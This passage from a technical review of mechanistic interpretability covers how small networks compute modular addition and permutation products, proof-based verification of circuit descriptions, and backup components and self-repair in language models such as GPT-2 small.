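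McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and counts them equally, so that the right answer scores *m*. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δ*m* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for *n* = 59, and eight for *n* = 5,900, to give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the top score. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of *n*, as does the largest number of factors *n* can have. In the researchers' experiments, the number of frequencies that MLPs and transformers learned grew in roughly the same way.

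The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. They learned about *n*/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 preferred frequencies that match exact cosets, which gives some support to McCracken and colleagues' account. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional version for certain other groups.

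The approximate Chinese Remainder account is deliberately abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a queue or a linked list. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features the account needs. Their definition also permits approximate cosets of almost any length, so finding that a neuron is active on one rules out few alternatives. The account's prediction about the number of frequencies is more informative.

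### Discs and tori

In December 2025, members of the same group made a stronger claim. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention fit the same template and also combine *a* and *b* in the same way.

They start from an earlier finding by McCracken and colleagues about the first MLP layer. Before the ReLU, most neurons there compute approximately

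cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are the neuron's phases, which shift the two waves. This is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no product of the two. If the phases are equal, as one might expect because *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, the expression becomes

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos φ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin φ

Every neuron with this frequency then mixes the same two quantities, whatever its phase, and these are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. Plotting them for all pairs of inputs fills a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons mix four quantities, the sine and cosine for each input. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for *a* and another for *b*. Neither shape is the circle that the Clock algorithm requires.

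The researchers tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as typical examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. In the Clock network, too, the neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were close together. For an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, the points formed a torus instead.

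They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. If the phases are equal, that pair should have *a* = *b*. For both kinds of attention, most neurons' pairs were on or near the line *a* = *b*. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds were less than a fifth as far from each other as either was from the MLP with separate inputs.

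Zhong and colleagues' measures gave a more mixed result. Distance irrelevance overlapped heavily between the two kinds of attention, but gradient symmetry separated most of the networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two are very close "under all metrics", which is hard to reconcile with the difference in gradient symmetry that they describe as very strong in their own table. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain a product term, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity.

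### Is the difference between multiplying and averaging real?

McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons add two waves, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons with products. Both may be right, because McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' inputs and Nanda and colleagues fitted the outputs, after the ReLU. Applying a non-linear function to a sum can create products.

The simplest example is squaring. If a neuron squares the sum of two waves with equal phases, its output is

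2 cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (1 + cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ))

The last term contains the sum of the angles, which the Clock algorithm computes in its second step. The factor in front of it depends on *a* − *b*, as in the Pizza algorithm, so one neuron can show features of both algorithms.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that this example is close to what happens in practice. They trained a two-layer network without attention to add modulo 23, then replaced its ReLUs with other functions. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value or the square, but its accuracy fell to around 4%, about chance, with functions such as *x* or *x*³, where flipping the sign of the input only flips the sign of the output. This is because ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the *x* parts cancel out across neurons with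 different phases. Multiplication and absolute value are therefore less clear signs of two different algorithms than they first appeared.

He and colleagues describe the whole network as a majority vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy score and the errors mostly cancel out. They prove that, with squaring and a balanced set of neurons covering all frequencies, the scores peak at the right answer but also have false peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 9, the right answer is 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. The false peaks come from the factor that depends on *a* − *b*. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) treat the sum over neurons in a Pizza network as numerical integration.

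### What was settled?

Zhong and colleagues believed that attention in their Clock network already produced the sum of the angles. The disc shows that the network's first MLP layer instead receives something very close to the midpoint. This corrects a factual claim about that network, and the correction holds however abstractly one defines an algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and say that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice", but their evidence for this is weaker. They re-examined Zhong and colleagues' Clock network but not the earlier one that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In that earlier network, two of the four attention heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines. The Clock formula also explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, whereas it would explain only about 80% if the network followed the Pizza formula on every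 circle. The network's scores therefore depend less on *a* − *b* than those of a pure Pizza network would.

Networks that share a disc may also use it differently in later layers. A midpoint's angle determines the answer, and its distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*. A network might let that distance affect the scores, as the Pizza formula does, or largely cancel it out. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared later layers by counting holes in the shapes formed by the activations, and found nearly identical results for the two kinds of attention. But a thin circle and a broad ring both have one hole, so this test can't detect whether the distance still affects the scores. A more direct test would be to move the midpoint towards or away from the centre without changing its angle, and measure how much the scores change.

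Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of description.

| Level of description | Constant and ordinary attention | Either of these and an MLP with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Function: *a* + *b* modulo *n* | same | same |
| Several frequencies, each favouring an approximate coset | same | same |
| Shape of the inputs to the first MLP layer | same (disc) | different (disc and torus) |
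| Dependence of the right answer's score on *a* − *b* | different in the published pair, overlapping across many networks | different |
| Gradient symmetry | usually different | different |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues unify even the last column by proposing that all the networks map a torus to a circle, since a disc is a flattened torus. This description is accurate, but it comes close to restating the task. The torus represents all pairs of inputs and the circle represents all answers, so any network that represents numbers on circles and adds correctly must map the torus to the circle. The approximate Chinese Remainder account is more informative because a network could use far more frequencies than it predicts, as the MLPs without embeddings did.

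The more detailed descriptions are still useful for some predictions. The difference between Clock and Pizza doesn't matter for predicting how many frequencies a network will need for a larger *n*, but it does matter for predicting which sums will fail after all but one circle has been removed, because only the Pizza formula predicts errors for opposite pairs. Whether the networks support the universality hypothesis also depends on the level of description. The shared disc considerably weakens Zhong and colleagues' counterexample, but agreement at a more abstract level is a weaker form of universality than having the same circuit.

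Work from 2026 mostly still relies on the Clock account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered", and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses the same trigonometric identities to explain how an image-generating model adds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats adding angles as a principle the network has learned. Replacing angle addition with midpoints would change these papers' claims about what happens between the embeddings and the output, but it would not undermine their claims about circles and frequencies.

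*The Discrete-Log Clock* also shows how much a description can depend on the researcher's choice of coordinates. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no clear pattern. But they use only a few frequencies when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms, meaning the powers to which one must raise a fixed base to get them. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents, so a computation that had looked unlike modular addition turned out to be modular addition of the logarithms.

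## Can a description be proved instead of tested?

Unless a network is tiny, researchers can test a description on only a sample of inputs and interventions, whereas a proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a description by how much it helps prove a claim about the network, such as that it answers at least 95% of inputs correctly.

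To prove a description, researchers turn it into a program called a verifier, which reads the network's weights and returns a number that is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Someone has to prove once, on paper, that this holds for any weights. A record of the verifier's run on a particular network then completes the proof for that network, so the proof's length is roughly the verifier's running time.

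Two verifiers need no description. One always returns zero, which is valid and instant but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes far too long for any realistic network. A good description should let a verifier get close to the true accuracy much faster than checking every input.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The model has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all for comparison. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

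Ablation isn't enough for a proof, because a proof must assume that whatever the description leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. The proofs for this network check fewer cases by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on 5, 20, 60, 31 if it is right on every simpler sequence that keeps the largest and last numbers but uses only one of the others, such as 5, 5, 60, 31. Shorter proofs rely on more of the description and avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

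| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Some of the shortest proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs are equally long for all the networks, but they give tighter bounds for networks in which this simplification is more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to measure a description's accuracy and simplicity together.

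### Networks that multiply permutations

Nobody disputed how these networks find the largest number, but for another task, researchers had published two different descriptions of the same kind of network, which makes it a harder case for the method.

The task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, *y* swaps the cups in the second and third places, and *x* swaps those in the first and second. Doing *y* and then *x* gives ACB and then CAB. The combined rearrangement is also a permutation, written *x* ⋆ *y*. The order of the swaps matters, because doing *x* first gives BCA.

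The permutations of a set of objects form a group. Combining any two gives another, one changes nothing, each can be undone, and combining three in a row gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. Addition modulo *n* also forms a group, so this task generalises modular addition. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs. The networks have one layer of neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for *x* and one for *y*, adds them and applies ReLU, and its output weights then raise or lower the scores of the 120 possible answers.

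*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the computation using matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for *x* and *y*, multiplies them, and gives each answer *z* a score that is highest when undoing *z* would cancel *x* ⋆ *y*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and this is the Clock algorithm. In one of the paper's networks for five objects, the representations accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the input weights, but the formula for the scores explained only 59% of their variance. The account also didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

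In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described the same networks using cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the cup in place 1 to place 4. They found that the numbers a neuron looks up are nearly constant across certain cosets, and that the two numbers add up to about zero when *x* ⋆ *y* belongs to one particular coset. When the neuron is active, it lowers the scores of answers in that coset relative to the others, so the network finds the answer by ruling out alternatives. But many choices of numbers would fit this description, including some whose sum is also close to zero when *x* ⋆ *y* is outside that coset, and a network with those numbers would often fail.

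### What both descriptions had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found how the neurons fit together. In the simplest circuit for five objects, we can think of each place as having a tag, which is just a number. There is one neuron for each pair of a starting place *j* and a final place *k*, or 25 in all. Its activation is

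ReLU(tag of the place from which *x* moves a cup to *k* − tag of the place to which *y* moves the cup from *j*)

If *x* ⋆ *y* moves the cup from *j* to *k*, both tags belong to the same place and the neuron is off. If the neuron is active, it lowers the score of every permutation that moves *j* to *k*.

Suppose the three places in the cup example have the tags 1, 2 and 4. The right answer moves the first cup to place 2, the second to place 3 and the third to place 1. The neurons for those moves are all off, so this answer gets no penalty. An answer that leaves every cup where it is does get one. For the first cup, *x* fills place 1 from place 2, which has the tag 2, while *y* leaves the cup in place 1, which has the tag 1, so the difference is 2 − 1 = 1. The differences for the other two cups are 1 − 4 = −3 and 4 − 2 = 2. ReLU changes the −3 to 0, so the total penalty is 1 + 2 = 3.

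If the tags are all different, every wrong answer receives a penalty. The differences for any answer add up to zero, because each tag is added once and subtracted once. So unless the differences are all zero, at least one must be positive.

Trained networks combine several circuits of this kind. Some of these circuits replace the five places with another set of points that the representation's matrices rearrange. A neuron's input numbers have this form if and only if both earlier descriptions hold for them. Neither description included the fact that the neurons in a circuit share one set of tags, or that together they cover every pair of places with equal weight.

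Chughtai and colleagues had observed that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, and the new account also explains why. The common one needs a set of 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

### From the description to a guarantee

The verifier that Wu and colleagues built works as follows:

1. Take a label for each neuron, which says what circuit it belongs to and what its role is there. Check that the labelled neurons form valid circuits.
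2. Build an idealised network that follows the labels exactly.
3. Calculate the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the idealised network. The lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough.
4. For each pair, use the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate the most that the real network could fall short of this lead.
5. Return the share of pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible shortfall.

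In the three-cup example, the lead is 1, the smallest gap between two tags. If the real network could fall short by at most 0.4 on a pair, its answer must be right. If it could fall short by 1.3, the pair doesn't count, even though the network may well answer correctly. Wrong labels can't inflate the result, because they only make the idealised network a worse match.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. For 45% of the networks, the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. They built another verifier from the coset description, but its lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. They could not get a useful bound from the matrix description either.

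The researchers' own verifier also returned 0% or close to it for most of the remaining networks. These failed proofs led the researchers to inspect the networks, and they found that 45% departed from the description. In some, the neurons of a circuit didn't share the same tags, and these networks also had higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of places were missing. The average guarantee rose from 50.4% to 91.7% when the researchers excluded these exceptions.

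The threefold saving doesn't include the time needed to find the labels. The researchers found them by running an automated procedure several times and keeping the best result, so brute force is the easier way to check a single network of this kind. The saving matters more as a measure of how much the description compresses the computation. It should increase for larger groups, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size, while the verifier takes time proportional to its square.

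Stander and colleagues supported the coset description with interventions, such as flipping the sign of one input's numbers or replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. The coset description can't apply to these networks because 53 is prime, yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as in the original experiments. Flipping one sign, for instance, reduced accuracy to zero in both cases. These interventions were coarse, and an interchange intervention on a specific variable would have tested the coset description more strictly.

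### Modular addition as numerical integration

Trying to write a short proof also exposed a gap in the accounts of modular addition. In a network with constant attention, the MLP turns the midpoint into scores for the answers. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this by running the MLP on every pair of numbers, but that doesn't explain how the MLP does it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the MLP performs numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles.

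Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Its input wave has a phase φ, and its output wave has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from a factor that depends only on *a* − *b*, infinitely many such neurons would compute the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

over the whole circle, where *w* is 2π times the frequency divided by *n*. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the right answer. In a real network, each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the neuron's weights.

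This gives a quick way to bound the error. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at any point the rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. For 100 evenly spaced neurons, the total error is at most 2π²/100, or about 0.2, for any *a*, *b* and *c*. The verifier only has to go through the neurons once, instead of trying every pair of numbers.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the actual error was between 3% and 5% for each of its four frequencies. The verifier could guarantee only that it was below limits of 48% to 70%. Any limit below 100% is informative, but these are loose, partly because the phases aren't perfectly even and the verifier can't account for errors that cancel out. The limits apply to the MLP's output, not the network's accuracy.

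In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. For 82% of the frequencies in those networks, the actual error was below 10%, and the guaranteed limit on the error was typically about half the limit available without the integration account.

The account also affects the debate about Clock and Pizza. Although this network had constant attention, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to the neurons' weaker response at the companion frequency, which is twice the main one. Scores that fit the Clock formula are therefore poor evidence that a network adds angles as the Clock algorithm does.

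### Loose bounds and growing errors

A poor bound may result from crude mathematics rather than a false description. The integration account is accurate to within a few percent, but its guarantee is more than ten times looser. The coset pattern was present in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, but the verifier based on it gave no guarantee. They acknowledge that turning an informal description into a verifier is an informal step, and that their coset verifier may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

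A good bound is stronger evidence, but the theorem only bounds the network's accuracy. It doesn't show which algorithm the network runs, and two different descriptions could lead to equally good bounds. The result for permutations is more convincing than the theorem alone because the verifier reaches a high bound only if the network's weights are close to those of a network that follows the description exactly.

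Such proofs are hard to use on large models mainly because worst-case errors compound. Suppose each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, a verifier has to allow for an error of about 10, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. Replacing a product of several matrices with one simple pattern caused only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the worst-case error bound was orders of magnitude larger and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a network. One alternative they suggest is to estimate what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case.

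### Guarantees for larger networks

Another obstacle is that someone had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The resulting bounds are useless for a whole model but informative for a single MLP layer. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the features' combined contribution to a neuron. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

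Other researchers have proved narrower claims about circuits without saying what algorithm the circuits run. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to prove that a circuit and the full network, given the same input, produce similar outputs for every possible small change to a set of images. On four image tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by testing on samples passed verification. All the circuits found by the paper's new method passed, and they were only slightly larger. The new method was much slower, taking about 50 minutes on one standard set of photographs instead of a quarter of a second.

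They also show why it isn't enough to check that each component of a circuit is necessary. Suppose a circuit combines three components by XOR, where one computes *b* and the other two both compute *a*. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of *a* doesn't, because they cancel. They prove that a one-by-one search avoids this problem if adding components can never make a circuit less faithful, and that a sufficiently broad guarantee about the activations outside the circuit ensures that it can't.

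For language models, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. They tested two of the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit on 60 sentences. When each embedding coordinate could change by up to 0.0005, the guarantee held in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other. The less stable head also attended to the repeated name in only 36 of the unaltered sentences, compared with 60 for the other head, so there was some sign of this gap without the proof, although Zhang and colleagues say that inspecting single inputs can't reveal it. The guarantees are fully proved only for the first layer. Those for deeper layers use an error estimate based on samples, with a safety margin.

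*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closer to proving a description. It examines a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a network the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit has three connections, and it agreed with a short reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Software also proved that each connection is necessary for some of the prompts, and that small changes to the final activations never alter the choice.

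However, Somani had to build this circuit rather than find it, by removing the network's normalisation steps, replacing an attention head with a symbolic program, and retraining a few weights. When Somani looked for an exact circuit for a similar task with brackets, without installing a program, the circuit had to include all 144 attention heads. The retraining had to be limited to a few weights because ordinary retraining could make the installed program unnecessary. In earlier trials on a tiny transformer, it restored the right answers, but other parts of the network took over the task.

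## What do backup components do to the match?

In Somani's trials, other parts of a network took over a task during retraining. Language models can do something similar within a single run, with their weights unchanged. When a researcher removes one component, others that had contributed little may start to supply the missing result. A component can therefore produce most of the result on ordinary inputs even though removing it barely changes the output.

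### Three ways to combine two components

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the normal input and 0 on a contrasting one, and a later component computes A OR B. Removing either one sets its output to 0, but the result is still 1. Removing both gives 0 and destroys the behaviour. A researcher who tests the components one at a time would therefore discard both.

Noising means patching from the contrasting run into the normal one, and denoising means the reverse. The table gives the later component's output for three ways of combining A and B.

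| Combination | Normal run | Noising one | Noising both | Contrasting run | Denoising one | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Noising or denoising components one at a time detects both parts of a sum. Noising also detects both parts of an AND but neither part of an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

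Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to explain why published circuits are often incomplete, since most discovery methods rely on noising. A search that permanently deletes connections, such as ACDC, finds only one part of an OR between A and B, because removing A makes B necessary. Which part it keeps depends on the search order, and either is enough to make the circuit faithful. Gradient methods such as EAP find neither part.

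Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising on three tasks in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits with the same number of connections, but removing them from the model did more harm. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the connections that only denoising found came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while those that only noising found typically combined different functions. Sorting connections by which search found them works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, some additive connections are misclassified.

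### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that when they removed the three name mover heads from the IOI circuit, eight other heads took over copying the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues later measured this change in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). In the intact model, the name movers directly added 2.52 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and the backup heads added 0.57. With the name movers removed, the backup heads added 1.68, and the overall lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

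The backups supplied about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads together lowered the lead by 0.77 before the removal and raised it by 0.39 afterward, a slightly larger change than the backups'. These heads include the negative name movers, which probably had less to suppress once the name movers were gone.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they remove the layer and let everything after it respond.

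For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also break later ones. After the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

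An ablation can leave a network's output unchanged whether or not the network has a backup. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals the input *u* and the researcher ablates it by setting it to zero. If *f* is 0 when *x* is intact and *u* when *x* is ablated, *y* stays at *u* because a backup provides a second way of producing the answer. If *f* is always −*x*, *y* stays at 0 because a later component was already cancelling *x*.

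### How much repair, and how much of it is normalisation?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the score rose after a head was removed.

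Some heads showed repair even though no attention head or MLP block came after them. The cause was normalisation, the rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, *S*, before the model calculates its scores. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

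change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, without any other component taking over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of its direct effect on average, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. Some of the remaining compensation came from a few MLP neurons that counteracted the head less once it was gone. These neurons differed between prompts, so a researcher couldn't add them to a circuit as a fixed set of backups.

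A few components usually matter far more than the others, and because repair is incomplete, circuit discovery can still find them when an ablation understates their effects. Borderline components are more likely to end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which can distort the size of the residual stream, or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the test.

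### Removing the primary heads first

Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx), the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for components that become important only after others have gone. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and CoAx ranks the remaining heads:

1. Remove each candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the whole primary set and record the output as a new baseline.
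3. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate as well and measure the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size in step 3.

The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the changes in all the tokens' scores, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gives it. If removing a head has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.20 after the primary set is removed, the head scores 0.19. A head with an effect of 0.20 both times scores zero, however important it is. The method doesn't need a list of right answers, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

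Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx could pick out the eight known backups from the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that aren't name movers. The table shows each ranking's AUROC for separating the backups from the other heads.

| How the heads are ranked | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Effect of removing it after the name movers have gone | 0.76 |
| Growth in that effect (CoAx) | 0.94 |
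| Growth in a gradient estimate of the effect | 0.94 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |

CoAx's ranking depended on which heads the researchers removed first. When they removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, with a similar effect on the output, the AUROC averaged only 0.40. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUROC to 0.98, so normalisation doesn't explain the result. But backups are rare, so even with an AUROC of 0.94, only four of CoAx's top eight heads were on the list of known backups.

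Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Let *q* be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is missing, and let the output be *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *b* is the backup's activation. While *q* is 1, changing *b* has no effect and the output's gradient with respect to *b* is zero, as it would be for a component with no connection to the output. When the primary component is removed, *q* is 0 and the output is *b*.

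The proof covers only a component's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The methods in the last two rows of the table use other information from the intact model, and they identify the backups about as well as CoAx does. The backup heads already attend to the right name in the intact model, so a researcher who knows what the missing head does could look for others with the same attention pattern. CoAx is more useful when the researcher doesn't know that head's role.

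Two further experiments tested whether these heads carry out the repair. In the first, the researchers removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so they couldn't respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held instead and 0.27 when random heads were, though the random figure varied widely. In the second, they compared the damage from removing heads separately and together.

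| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The last row shows the pattern expected of an OR, but imperfectly, because the model still had about half of its original lead of 2.57 after losing all eleven heads.

The evidence outside IOI is weaker because no other circuit has a published list of backups. Across 12 tests with four kinds of primary head, CoAx's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measure of how much repair each head did. Gong and colleagues also tested CoAx on eight other models, using a task of continuing repeated sequences. In every model, removing the heads CoAx selected along with the primary ones did more harm than removing random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. A gradient method that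 used only the intact model had a factor of 6.9, so CoAx's large advantage on IOI did not carry over.

### A task without a compact backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and didn't find one. Their task depends on whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in GPT-2 small and in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The circuits contained about 2% to 13% of the models' connections and restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

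The researchers then deleted each circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuit restored less than 0.1% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-scoring connections, the best replacement restored 2% to 6%. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the original connections were necessary, but they don't rule out a backup spread over many connections or one that a different search would find.

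This result doesn't contradict the findings on IOI, even though both studies include GPT-2 small. The name movers act near the end of the computation, so removing them leaves the earlier information for the backups to use. One of the highest-scoring connections in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first MLP block. If removing it cuts off information that later components need, a backup further along would have no information to use. Deleting only the last components in an animacy circuit would allow a closer comparison with the IOI experiment.

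Some jobs may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda report informally that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which help continue repeated patterns. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit for redundancy, and a backup for one step doesn't imply that the other steps have one.

### Why would training produce backups?

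A backup that acts only after an ablation seems wasteful, because nobody ablates a model during normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produces these backups. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random activations so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may contribute to the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate, without direct evidence, that training itself sometimes breaks a component, which would favour networks that still work without it.

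Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads might then be able to copy a name, with the earliest usually doing so and leaving a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher removed that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would copy the name.

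Some evidence fits this account. The backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text, so they don't act only when the name movers fail. They also start copying names on IOI if a researcher gives them the version of the residual stream that the name movers read. The account fits less well with specialised steps, such as those of the S-inhibition heads, which later layers can't easily repeat.

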